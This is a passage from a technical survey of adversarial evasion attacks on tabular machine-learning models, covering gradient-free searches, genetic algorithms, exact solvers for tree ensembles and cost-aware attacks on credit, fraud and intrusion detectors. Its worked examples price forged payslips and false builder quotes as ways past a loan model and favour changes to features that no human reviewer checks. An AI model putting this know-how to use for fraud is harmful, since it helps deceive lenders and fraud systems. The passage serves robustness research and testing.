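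The mined denial constraints did not improve this result, as CaFA did just as well when it only froze features. Ben-Tov and colleagues examined the failures and found that FastADC had learned coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed finer relationships between the shares of different kinds of links. For example, the shares of empty and external links can't add up to more than 100%. FastADC compared each feature only with the same feature in another row, so it couldn't directly express a rule about a sum.

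## Searching without gradients

Many of the models that banks and network operators use are tree ensembles, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Some domain rules, such as one requiring a loan term of either 36 or 60 months, have no useful gradient either. An outside attacker can also rarely see a model's internals, and so cannot compute a gradient even when one exists. An attack that tests altered rows and compares the model's outputs avoids all three problems, and it works the same way on a random forest as on a neural network.

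A search without gradients can require trying thousands of rows for a single loan application. A bank would notice an applicant who submitted that many forms, so some of these attacks are more useful to developers testing their own models or to attackers with a substitute model.

### Estimated gradients and trees

A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring how much the score moves. ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation), originally an image attack, does this for one feature after another. It often fails on trees, as a small ensemble shows. The row has three features, a, b and c, all equal to 0.3, and each tree has a single split:

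| Tree | Score below the threshold | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| a, threshold 0.8 | +2 | −3 |
| b, threshold 0.4 | +1 | −1 |
| c, threshold 0.4 | +1 | −2 |

The model rejects the row if the total is positive, and here it is 4. If ZOO raises each feature in turn by 0.01, the total stays at 4, so the estimated gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. With steps of 0.1, raising b lowers the total to 2 and raising c lowers it to 1. The attack therefore depends on whether its test steps are large enough to cross a split, and a black-box attacker doesn't know where the splits are.

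*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a July 2026 preprint, measured how much this matters for cybersecurity models by comparing ZOO with two attacks that don't estimate the slope of the score. Square Attack moves random groups of features to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the changes that raise the loss. HopSkipJump, explained below, uses only the predicted class. The table shows XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over magnitude limits from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

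| Data | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| UNSW-NB15, network intrusions | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 80.6% |
| NF-ToN-IoT, connected devices | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| HIKARI-2021, encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% | 89.4% |

An evaluator who ran only ZOO on the phishing data would conclude that the model was almost immune. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack persisted across five random seeds, averaging 53 to 58 percentage points with a standard deviation of at most 3.5.

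The difference in query budgets doesn't explain ZOO's failure. With 48 features, ZOO made 980 queries per row at each limit, while Square Attack made 150. On the phishing data, ZOO did no better against XGBoost with ten times as many steps. On UNSW-NB15, letting it test every feature instead of an eighth of them lowered the average accuracy from 96.4% to 85.2%, so its changes could probably cross some of the splits there. ZOO was more effective against random forests. On the device data, average accuracy under ZOO was 67.9% for a random forest and 97.3% for XGBoost.

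HopSkipJump ran on 120 rows and the other two attacks on 300, so small differences in their results mean little. The experiment is good evidence that ZOO can miss weaknesses in a tree ensemble. It doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed, because the attacks ignored domain rules.

### MOEVA: evolving a population of rows

MOEVA, the search attack by Simonetto and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a complete row, and the first generation is all copies of the original row. In preliminary experiments this worked better than starting from random rows, since the original already satisfies the feasibility constraints.

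MOEVA computes three numbers for each candidate and tries to make all of them small:

- the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape, such as "will default"
- the distance from the original row
- the total penalty for broken rules, using the same penalties as CPGD.

A candidate is a valid adversarial example if the probability is below the model's threshold, the distance is at most ε and the penalty is zero. MOEVA doesn't add these three numbers, so they don't need weights. The penalty is itself a sum, so its terms still need scaling as in CPGD.

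Each generation goes through four steps.

**Crossover.** MOEVA picks pairs of parents and two cut points, then swaps the features between the cuts. Suppose one parent has an income of 52,000 with the original term and instalment, and the other has the original income with a term of 60 months and an instalment of 266.93. If the cuts enclose both the term and the instalment, one child combines the higher income with a consistent longer loan. If a cut falls between them, one child gets 60 months with the original instalment of 398.57, which breaks the formula. Linked features are therefore more likely to stay consistent if they are next to each other in the table.

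**Mutation.** MOEVA then randomly changes the children's mutable features, keeping each value within its permitted range. It uses polynomial mutation, which makes mostly small changes. With a common setting, half of the changes are smaller than 3.2% of the feature's range, or about 6,500 if income can range from 0 to 200,000, and about 2% are larger than 17%. Random changes almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so an implementation has to accept small deviations from the instalment formula or recompute the instalment.

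**Evaluation.** MOEVA queries the model for each child's probability and calculates its distance and penalty.

**Selection.** The parents and children compete for places in the next generation. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Here are five candidates, with a threshold of 0.5 and an ε of 0.4:

| Candidate | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
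|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |

B dominates D because it has a lower probability and a smaller distance. No candidate dominates A, B, C or E, so these four form the first front. MOEVA fills the next generation with the first front, then with the candidates that would be undominated if the first front were removed, and so on. If a whole front doesn't fit, the selection algorithm, R-NSGA-III, compares candidates with a set of reference directions, each representing a different balance of the three objectives. It gives priority to candidates near directions with few survivors so far, which keeps the population varied.

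Candidate C is infeasible, but it survives because it has the lowest probability of default. A later mutation may remove the violation. CPGD can also pass through infeasible rows, but it follows one row at a time, whereas MOEVA can keep feasible and infeasible candidates together.

After the last generation, a filter applies the three conditions to every candidate. Of the five above, only E passes.

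### How much searching is enough

MOEVA's success rate depends heavily on the number of generations. Against the neural network for loans, it rose from 95.5% after 50 generations to 98.5% after 200. On the botnet data, it rose from 12.9% after 100 generations to 99.5% after 500, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 would have wrongly reported that the model was fairly robust.

MOEVA also works on random forests, where it found feasible adversarial examples for 41.5% of loan applications, 39.3% of malware files, 31.9% of phishing addresses and 5.4% of botnet rows. These rates are much lower than for neural networks on the loan and botnet data, but the forests aren't necessarily that much more robust. A forest's predicted probability changes in steps, so many mutations leave it unchanged, and selection has less information for choosing between candidates. For every malware file, MOEVA could satisfy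 the rules and the distance limit, and it could also change the prediction, but it did all three in the same example for only 39.3% of files.

The first objective requires the model's probability. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses MOEVA to represent attackers who can query a model, and defines this scenario as access to the model's binary output. If that output is only "accept" or "refuse", the first objective would have the same value for every refused row, and selection couldn't favour candidates that were getting closer to acceptance. A bank may also return "refuse" for any row that breaks a rule, as the paper assumes in its diagram of the problem. An infeasible candidate such as C would then score no better on this objective than the original.

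### CAA: the cheap attack first

Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, combines MOEVA with CAPGD, the gradient attack with an adaptive step size. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the rows that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Check each result for misclassification, feasibility and distance, and keep the successes.
4. Run MOEVA on the original versions of the rows that remain, and apply the same checks.

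CAA saves time by running CAPGD before MOEVA, because CAPGD takes a few seconds while MOEVA takes about a minute or more. When Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network called RLN on the loan data, MOEVA alone took 50 seconds and CAA took 10. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, so CAA took slightly longer than MOEVA for all five networks.

CAA also finds more adversarial examples than either of its component attacks alone. Across four datasets and five networks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows where the search attacks failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 that the other attacks missed. BF*, a least-cost path search covered with the cost-based attacks in the next section, would have added only five more.

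MOEVA starts again from the original row without using CAPGD's failed attempt, even if that attempt fooled the model and broke only one rule. Adding such attempts to the first generation might save time, but it could also make the population less varied.

By default, CAA runs 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, so every row that reaches MOEVA takes about 10,000 model evaluations. Even this can be too few. RLN's robust accuracy on the botnet data was 94.0% with the default, below 40% with 200 generations and zero with 1,000. Two other networks remained robust throughout, so the larger budget gives somewhat better evidence of their robustness. On tree ensembles, CAA would have to rely on MOEVA alone.

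### A2PM: patterns learned from the data

Random mutations waste many queries on values that no real row would contain. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduces A2PM, a method that restricts the changes in advance to patterns learned from data. A2PM was designed for network intrusion detection and needs only the predicted class and knowledge of the features. It learns separate patterns for each class, so an altered attack connection should still look like an attack connection.

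For numerical features, A2PM learns an interval from the smallest to the largest value seen in the class. It then raises or lowers a value by a random share of the interval's width, without leaving the interval. If refused applicants have between 2 and 22 open accounts and the share is 0.1, a value of 9 can become 7 or 11. The method can update its intervals as new data arrive.

For categorical features, it records which combinations of values occur together. Suppose the refused applications contain three combinations of purpose and term:

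- car, 36 months
- home, 60 months
- medical, 36 months.

An applicant with a 36-month car loan can switch to either of the other two, but not to a 60-month medical loan. The evaluator can also lock a feature. If the term is locked at 36 months, the applicant can switch only to the 36-month medical loan.

A2PM applies these patterns and checks the predicted class, repeating until the prediction changes or the attack runs out of attempts. It is simple and fast because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem, but it doesn't measure which unsuccessful change came closest to changing the prediction.

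The learned patterns are stricter than real domain rules in some respects and looser in others. They may exclude 60-month medical loans only because few people have asked for one and the data contains none. They also use a separate interval for each feature, so they don't enforce constraints between features, such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts.

### Attacks that see only the decision

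An applicant usually learns whether the bank accepted the application, but not the score. Decision-based attacks work with this alone. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from any row that the model accepts and does the following:

1. Search along the line between the accepted row and the original by repeated halving, and stop just on the accepted side of the boundary.
2. Make small random changes to this row and record which ones the model accepts.
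3. Average the changes, counting the refused ones in reverse. This gives a direction that leads further into the accepted region.
4. Take a step in that direction, then return to the first step.

The boundary attack also starts from an accepted row. It takes random steps near the boundary and keeps those that bring the row closer to the original while it stays accepted. Both attacks can work on trees because decisions change at the boundary, even if scores are flat elsewhere. In a table, however, the repeated halving can produce invalid values, such as a term of 48 months.

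Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted these two attacks and ZOO to fraud detection at Sony. Their public experiment used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications, and treated refused applications as fraud. They attacked 82 applications that an XGBoost model had correctly refused.

Without changes, all three attacks failed on every row. The standard software counted an application as accepted when its risk score fell below 0.5, but this model rejected any application scoring above 0.192. Low thresholds are common in fraud detection because fraud is rare and most scores are low. An attack that lowered a score from 0.62 to 0.49 would have stopped and reported success, although the application was still far from acceptance. Once the attacks used the correct threshold, all three succeeded on every row.

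Many altered rows still had impossible values, and 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible. Cartella and colleagues therefore corrected each candidate during the search. They rounded features that had to be whole numbers, replaced negative amounts with zero, and set yes-or-no features to 0 or 1. In each one-hot block, they set the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. They also restored four features that they assumed an applicant couldn't edit, such as age and credit history. The success rate remained at 100%.

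Their final change was to the distance. Let h be 1 if a human reviewer checks a feature and 0 otherwise, and let v be its importance to the model, from 0 to 1. They multiply the change in that feature by

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

With α and β both at 0.5, the weights are:

| | Important (v = 0.9) | Unimportant (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by a reviewer | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Not checked | 0.05 | 0.45 |

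Unlike LowProFool, this norm treats a feature's importance to the model separately from whether anyone checks it, so it gives the smallest penalty to changes in features that matter to the model but that nobody checks. The table shows how many of ten checked features each attack changed per row.

| Attack | Standard norm | Custom norm | Custom norm, four features locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
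| HopSkipJump | 6.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| ZOO | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The custom norm helped the boundary attack most. But the list of checked features was an assumption, and no loan officers reviewed the rows. One of the least noticeable examples changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, from a small positive balance to no account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A bank can often verify whether someone has an account. The attacks also didn't enforce relationships between features, so some of the altered applications may be impossible despite the 100% success rate.

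ZOO succeeded every time here but failed in the 2026 cybersecurity experiments. Both attacked XGBoost, but under quite different conditions. Cartella and colleagues set no fixed magnitude limit, and most of their columns were one-hot, where a complete switch is a large change. In the cybersecurity experiments, no feature could move by more than 0.3 standard deviations. ZOO can therefore work on some tree ensembles, but its failure is poor evidence that a model is robust.

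Cartella and colleagues also tested a fraud-detection system in production. They prepared 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a substitute model and submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6%) without human review. The sample is small and the system is undisclosed.

### Boundary on the Table and mixed features

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed a decision-based attack for rows that mix numbers and categories. It ranks features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and changes high-ranking features more often. The search has three stages:

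1. Make random changes, gradually widening the search, until the predicted class changes.
2. Repeatedly halve the gap between the last unsuccessful row and the first successful one.
3. Move the most heavily changed feature part of the way back towards its original value. Keep the result if the model still misclassifies it, then try again.

Numerical features receive random steps, which the attack clips to the permitted range and rounds if necessary. For categories, it needs some idea of which options are close together, and it takes this from the SHAP values too. The probability of switching from category v to category w is proportional to

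exp(−(|SHAP(v)| − |SHAP(w)|)² / 2σ²)

Suppose the absolute SHAP values are 0.10 for "car", 0.12 for "home" and 0.30 for "medical", and σ is 0.1. The formula gives 0.98 for a switch from "car" to "home" and 0.14 for a switch from "car" to "medical", so the attack proposes "home" about seven times as often. But because the formula uses absolute values, a purpose that raises the acceptance score by 0.10 counts the same as one that lowers it by 0.10, even though they have opposite effects for the attacker.

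The attack is presented as needing only labels, but SHAP values normally require the model's scores. An attacker who sees only labels would have to compute the SHAP values on a substitute model or make many extra queries.

Kazoom and colleagues tested seven kinds of model, including XGBoost, random forests and TabPFN, on five datasets and reported success rates between 95.4% and 100%. These rates are hard to interpret because the results don't include the distances between the original and altered rows, and almost any model's prediction will change if the row changes enough. The pseudocode also returns the first refined row that the model still misclassifies, which could leave most of the perturbation in place.

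Two of the datasets suit this test poorly. In Balance-Scale, the task is to predict which way a scale tips from the weights on both sides and their distances from the centre. Moving a weight can change the correct answer, so a new prediction may be right. The tic-tac-toe data record finished games, where changing a square can alter the winner or create an impossible board. The attack succeeded on 100% of rows in both datasets, but many of those successes may not be model errors.

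### Solving a tree ensemble exactly

An attacker with a copy of the trees can use their structure instead of sending queries. Since the score changes only at splits, all that matters is which side of each split the row is on. The three-tree example has eight possible cases. These are the five that matter:

| Features moved to their threshold | Total | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
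| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b and c | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| a | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The other three cases move a together with b, c or both, although moving a alone is enough. The sparsest attack moves only a, by 0.5, while the smallest attack under each of the other norms moves b and c by 0.1 each. If k = 1 and the ℓ∞ limit is 0.1, this row has no adversarial example.

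A real ensemble with hundreds of trees has far too many cases to list. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be 0 or 1. Standard solvers can then find the smallest perturbation.

In the example, let p_a be 1 if a is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and define p_b and p_c in the same way for the threshold of 0.4. The total is then

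5p_a + 2p_b + 3p_c − 6

The row starts with all three variables at 1, which gives a total of 4. The attack succeeds if the total is at most zero. For larger trees, the program also needs a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the row reaches that leaf. Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and the split variables must match the path to it. If several trees split on the same feature, the variables for those splits must also be consistent, since a value below 0.4 is also below 0.8.

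The norm determines the objective:

| Norm | What the solver minimises |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | (1 − p_a) + (1 − p_b) + (1 − p_c) |
| ℓ1 | 0.5(1 − p_a) + 0.1(1 − p_b) + 0.1(1 − p_c) |
| ℓ2, squared | 0.25(1 − p_a) + 0.01(1 − p_b) + 0.01(1 − p_c) |
| ℓ∞ | m, where m is at least 0.5(1 − p_a), 0.1(1 − p_b) and 0.1(1 − p_c) |

Even the squared ℓ2 distance is linear here, because crossing each split adds a fixed amount that the attacker can compute in advance.

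The problem is hard because a split can't be half crossed. Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, which makes it easy. The best fractional solution crosses c completely and b halfway, at an ℓ1 distance of 0.15, but no actual row can do this. The solver then treats b crossed and b not crossed as separate problems, and continues dividing until it can prove that 0.2 is the smallest possible distance. In the worst case, the number of problems doubles with every split.

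Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble can produce a given class is NP-complete, because small trees can represent logical conditions. For example, a formula may require many conditions such as "A or B or not C" to hold at once. One tree can represent each condition by returning 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. If the model accepts a row only when every tree returns 1, finding an accepted row means satisfying the whole formula, which is a known NP-complete problem.

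If the solver finishes without finding an adversarial example within ε, none exists, a guarantee that search attacks can't provide. An evaluator can also add domain rules to the program as long as they are linear, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts". The instalment formula isn't linear in general, but with a fixed interest rate it becomes one linear equation for 36 months and another for 60, and a 0-or-1 variable can select between them.

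### Searching over leaves

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, give up the guarantee of an exact answer in exchange for speed. Each leaf corresponds to a box of feature values, such as "a below 0.8 and b at least 0.4". A choice of one leaf per tree is possible if the boxes overlap, and the nearest row to the original within that overlap is easy to compute by clipping each feature. The attack starts from a row that already has the wrong prediction and then:

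1. Lists the possible combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf.
2. Discards those that the model classifies correctly.
3. Moves to the combination that comes closest to the original row.
4. Stops when no such move reduces the distance.

Suppose the search starts with all three features at their thresholds, where the total is −6 and the ℓ1 distance is 0.7. Returning feature a to its original value leaves a total of −1 and a distance of 0.2. Returning b or c as well would restore the rejection, so the search stops at the best solution. But if it starts with only feature a changed, at a distance of 0.5, it gets stuck immediately, because returning a restores the rejection and changing b or c increases the distance. Running the search from several starting points reduces this risk.

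Zhang and colleagues report that their attack can be thousands of times faster than mixed-integer programming on large ensembles, and that it finds smaller perturbations than decision-based attacks. However, decision-based attacks are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have no access to the trees.

### Attacking many rows with the same model

Developers often need adversarial examples for thousands of rows, and the attacks above start from scratch for each one. Successful attacks on one model tend to change the same few features, and Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) use this to speed up the search in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They first run the full attack on some of the rows and record which features change. For the remaining rows, they allow changes only to those features.

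Fixing the other features at their original values makes the trees much smaller. For instance, if c stays at 0.3, its tree always returns +1, so the solver can replace it with a constant. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, because the fixed features keep those values in the altered row. A failed search doesn't rule out an adversarial example for the full ensemble, so one version of the method then runs the complete search.

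That second search protects against missed attacks, but not against unnecessarily large ones. If the earlier rows had suggested that only a was worth changing, the restricted search would succeed in the three-tree example at a distance of 0.5, without testing changes to b and c, which together need only 0.2 under ℓ1. A developer who wants to know whether an adversarial example exists can accept this, but one who wants the smallest perturbation still needs the full search.

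## Limits set by the attacker's cost and gain

A fraudster wouldn't necessarily choose the smallest perturbation. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraud detector that uses two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 counts as imperceptible, let alone a change from an Android phone to an iPhone. And an attacker who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to stop at $201. This attacker cares about what the changes cost and how much the transaction brings in.

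This idea predates most of the attacks in this literature. Kireev and colleagues recount that early work on adversarial machine learning looked for the cheapest way to evade a model, but researchers largely replaced costs with norms once image attacks became the main subject.

### A budget or a required profit

Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning the row x into x′. It can be in money, time or computation, and it is zero only if nothing changes. An attacker with a budget B looks for a row x′ such that

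prediction(x′) ≠ y, c(x, x′) ≤ B and x′ ∈ F

where F is again the set of feasible rows. Unlike a distance, the cost can depend on direction. Opening an account may be free, for example, while closing one means paying off a debt.

A budget treats every success as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues' other version adds the gain g(x′), which the attacker receives if the attack works, and requires a profit of at least τ:

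prediction(x′) ≠ y, g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ and x′ ∈ F

If the attacker can't change the gain, this limit is the same as a separate budget of g(x) − τ for each row. An applicant who values the loan at 2,500 and wants to come out at least 700 ahead will spend up to 1,800. If the loan is worth only 600 to the applicant, no attack is worthwhile.

### Searching for the cheapest row

Kireev and colleagues turn the problem into a search over a graph in which each node is a feasible row and each edge joins two rows that differ in one feature. An edge's weight is the cost of that change, and the costs of several changes add up. Continuous features can take only values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may leave out the cheapest attack.

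Suppose the loan applicant considers three changes. A false quote from a builder costs 20 and supports changing the loan's purpose from "car" to "home". A forged payslip showing an income of 58,000 costs 300. A 60-month term adds 1,667 in interest. The model accepts applications that score above 0.5.

| Changes | Total price | Acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 |
| Purpose | 20 | 0.34 |
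| Payslip | 300 | 0.42 |
| Purpose and payslip | 320 | 0.46 |
| Term | 1,667 | 0.52 |
| Purpose and term | 1,687 | 0.56 |
| Payslip and term | 1,967 | 0.64 |
| All three | 1,987 | 0.68 |

Uniform-cost search finds the cheapest attack as follows:

1. Put the original row in a queue.
2. Take out the row with the lowest total price.
3. If the model accepts it, stop.
4. Otherwise, add its neighbours that fit the budget and go back to step 2.

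In the example, the search goes down the table and stops at the fifth row, with a price of 1,667. Every change has a positive price, so no later row can be cheaper. This search needs only the model's decisions, but in a table with many features it may have to test a huge number of cheap rows before finding one that works.

To save time, A* search ranks candidates by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. It still finds the cheapest attack if the estimate is never too high. Kireev and colleagues tested a version whose estimate is the model's confidence in the original class multiplied by a constant λ, which can be too high. With λ at 10,000, the search would test the payslip first (300 + 5,800) and then the payslip with the longer term (1,967 + 3,600). The model accepts that row, so the search stops with an attack that costs 300 more than the cheapest one.

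The attack they recommend, Universal Greedy, is faster still. It chooses the neighbour with the largest rise in the score per unit of cost and discards the others. In the example it switches the purpose first, which raises the score by 0.04 at a cost of 20, then adds the payslip and finally the term, for a total cost of 1,987. With a budget of 1,800 it would fail, because the third change would exceed the budget. It could undo the change of purpose, but that leads only to rows it has already tested or can't afford. BF*, from Simonetto and colleagues' comparison, is also a best-first search.

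The example makes one exception to the graph's rule that each move changes a single feature. The term and the instalment have to change together, so no series of single-feature changes leads from 36 months to 60. In the table, both changes count as one move. Kireev and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out features that depend on each other.

### Norms as price lists

Many of the limits in earlier sections correspond to particular price lists:

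- If every changed feature costs 100, a budget of 300 allows three changes. This is a sparsity limit with k = 3.
- If the price of a change is wᵢ|δᵢ|, the total is a weighted ℓ1 norm. Dividing each change by the feature's scale is one choice of weights.
- If the price is δᵢ², the total is the squared ℓ2 norm, and a budget of ε² gives the usual limit.

An ℓ∞ limit doesn't fit this pattern because its total is the largest cost of any single change rather than the sum, so the attacker's other changes add nothing to it. The general definition of c(x, x′) allows such a cost, but the graph search doesn't, since it adds costs along a path.

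A price list can also combine these forms. If a forged payslip costs 300 plus 0.01 for each unit of extra income, someone with a true income of 48,000 would pay 400 to claim 58,000 and 1,500 to claim 168,000. For categories, the evaluator can price each switch separately, whereas the Euclidean distance between one-hot encodings is √2 for every switch. Kireev and colleagues regard LowProFool's importance weights as another special case. In CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues use the size and number of changes as stand-ins for cost but don't price them.

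### Prices in three datasets

Kireev and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, with prices based partly on those in darknet markets at the time. The last column gives the models' accuracy with all features, and then without the ones an attacker could change.

| Data | Examples of prices | Gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot, 3,400 accounts | $0.025 for likes per tweet, $2 for replies | number of followers | 77.5% / 77.3% |
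| IEEECIS, 600,000 card transactions | $0.10 for the device, $0.20 for the email domain, $20 for the card type | transaction amount | 75.5% / 68.5% |
| HomeCredit, 300,000 loan applicants | $0.10 for the hour of application, $100 for car ownership, $1,000 for education | loan amount | 68.0% / 55.6% |

In the loan data, the cost of some changes isn't proportional to their size. For example, an applicant can raise a credit score by paying someone with a good record to share an account (piggybacking). Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the distance to the top score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

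Against logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, the greedy attack succeeded on an average of 45.3% of card transactions with a budget of $10, 56.6% with $30 and 68.2% with no limit. On the Twitter data, it succeeded on 87.0% of accounts with no limit but only 21.6% when the cost couldn't exceed the gain. Most of the attacks that succeeded without a limit would therefore have lost money if a follower is worth one dollar, which is the exchange rate implied by subtracting dollars from followers.

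The greedy search usually found an attack close to the cheapest possible on the transaction data. Its attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average against TabNet and 1.80 times across the three models. The median attack cost exactly the minimum, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. The greedy search also had a higher success rate and a lower cost than a version of PGD with the same prices. That comparison used only TabNet because PGD needs a gradient.

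Successful attacks on TabNet made an average profit of $125 per transaction, and nearly every transaction tested had an adversarial example. On the loan data, average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000. The loan figures count the whole loan as gain, as if the applicant repaid none of it.

The main experiments also assume that the attacker can't change the gain. In a follow-up experiment, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the transaction amount at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar, and found that profits hardly changed. But this cost exactly cancels the extra gain, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when each extra dollar costs much less than $1.

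### Training against attackers with a budget

Adversarial training needs thousands of adversarial examples, and the graph search may evaluate the model thousands of times for each one. Kireev and colleagues therefore use PGD during training, with a looser version of the budget that allows fractions of a category. If the cheapest switch of purpose costs 20, moving halfway from "car" to any other purpose costs 10. For numerical features, they set separate costs for increases and decreases. The permitted region is a weighted ℓ1 ball, which PGD can project onto quickly. It contains every row the attacker could afford, but also some that nobody could submit, such as rows with fractional categories.

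The training worked when the defender guessed the attacker's budget correctly. Attackers made a substantial profit only if they spent more than the budget assumed in training. For example, a defender who trained for a budget of 10 remained exposed to an attacker with a budget of 1,000.

Training for a large budget also reduces accuracy, because the model learns to rely less on features that an attacker can change cheaply. On the card transactions, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the three changeable features was better. On the Twitter data, there was little point in this training, since removing the changeable features reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

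Training with a fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and a budget of 4,000 even increased some attackers' profits. This is probably because the budget is the same for every loan, while an attacker who could gain 500,000 will spend far more than 4,000. When Kireev and colleagues set the training budget for each row to the attacker's gain from that row minus τ, robustness improved against both kinds of attacker. With τ at 1 million, the attack's success rate fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. They recommend this version when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

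### CoEvA2 and the size of the overdraft

An earlier attack on a real bank's system already took the gain into account. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, worked with BGL BNP Paribas on a random forest that decides whether customers may overdraw their accounts. Each request has 46 features, of which an attacker could change 16. Their genetic algorithm, CoEvA2, minimises a weighted sum of four numbers:

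- the average penalty for broken domain rules (weight 1,000)
- 1 divided by the overdraft amount (weight 100)
- the model's probability for the correct class (weight 2)
- the ℓ2 distance from the original (weight 1).

They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. They counted an attack as relevant if the overdraft exceeded 1,000 currency units. The table shows the share of requests for which each version found a suitable row.

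| Objectives | Feasible | Fools the model | Both | Both, and above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without the distance | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the amount | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |

Leaving out the amount made it slightly easier to fool the model with a feasible row, but none of the resulting overdrafts was large enough to matter. Counting only feasible misclassifications would therefore have favored a version that earns the attacker almost nothing. Without the distance, the search moved so far from the original row that it never found a feasible one.

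CoEvA2 includes the attacker's gain but not the monetary cost of the attack. In the successful runs, the overdraft amount reached the system's maximum, about 100 million currency units, within 200 generations. A request of that size would presumably attract attention, but the attack does not account for that risk. The formula also values money oddly because it uses 1 divided by the amount, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts a hundred times as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

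After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on 4,000 of the adversarial examples, CoEvA2 found no valid attack from another 4,000 requests. Simonetto and colleagues developed MOEVA from CoEvA2, dropping the amount objective and keeping the other three.

### Difficulty weights in intrusion detection

Network attackers rarely have a price list, but some features of a connection are clearly harder to change than others. Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020), in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, sort the features into groups by difficulty:

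| Weight | Features |
|---|---|
| 0 | those the attacker can't control, such as traffic from other hosts, and those computed from other features |
| 1 | independent features that don't affect any others |
| 2 | independent features from which the system computes others |
| 3 | statistics over many packets, and timings with physical limits |

They add these weights to the Carlini–Wagner attack, replacing its plain ℓ2 norm with a weighted norm like LowProFool's, ‖δ ⊙ w‖₂. A weight of 0 would let the attack change a feature without penalty, so the attack also needs a mask that keeps zero-weight features at their original values.

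The weights also give a rough cost for the whole attack, which is the total weight of the features it may use divided by the total weight of all features. If the weights in a table add up to 20 and the attacker uses features with weights 1, 1 and 2, the cost is 0.2. Some attacks on neural networks for intrusion detection succeeded every time using less than 10% of the features, with an average change below 0.2.

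These weights only rank the features by how much effort they take to change. Nobody checked whether a timing feature takes three times as much effort as a packet count, or ten times. *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also rates how easily an attacker can manipulate each network feature, and gives the example of adding padding to a packet. Padding can change several features at once, including the maximum packet length, so adding up a weight for each feature would count the same action several times.

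### Whose prices?

Cost limits are open to the objection that their prices are guesses. Kireev and colleagues say they chose some of the loan prices "for the sake of an example". Even a real market price can mislead, because an attacker can spread it over several uses. A stolen card may cost $20, but a fraudster who uses it for ten transactions pays $2 for each.

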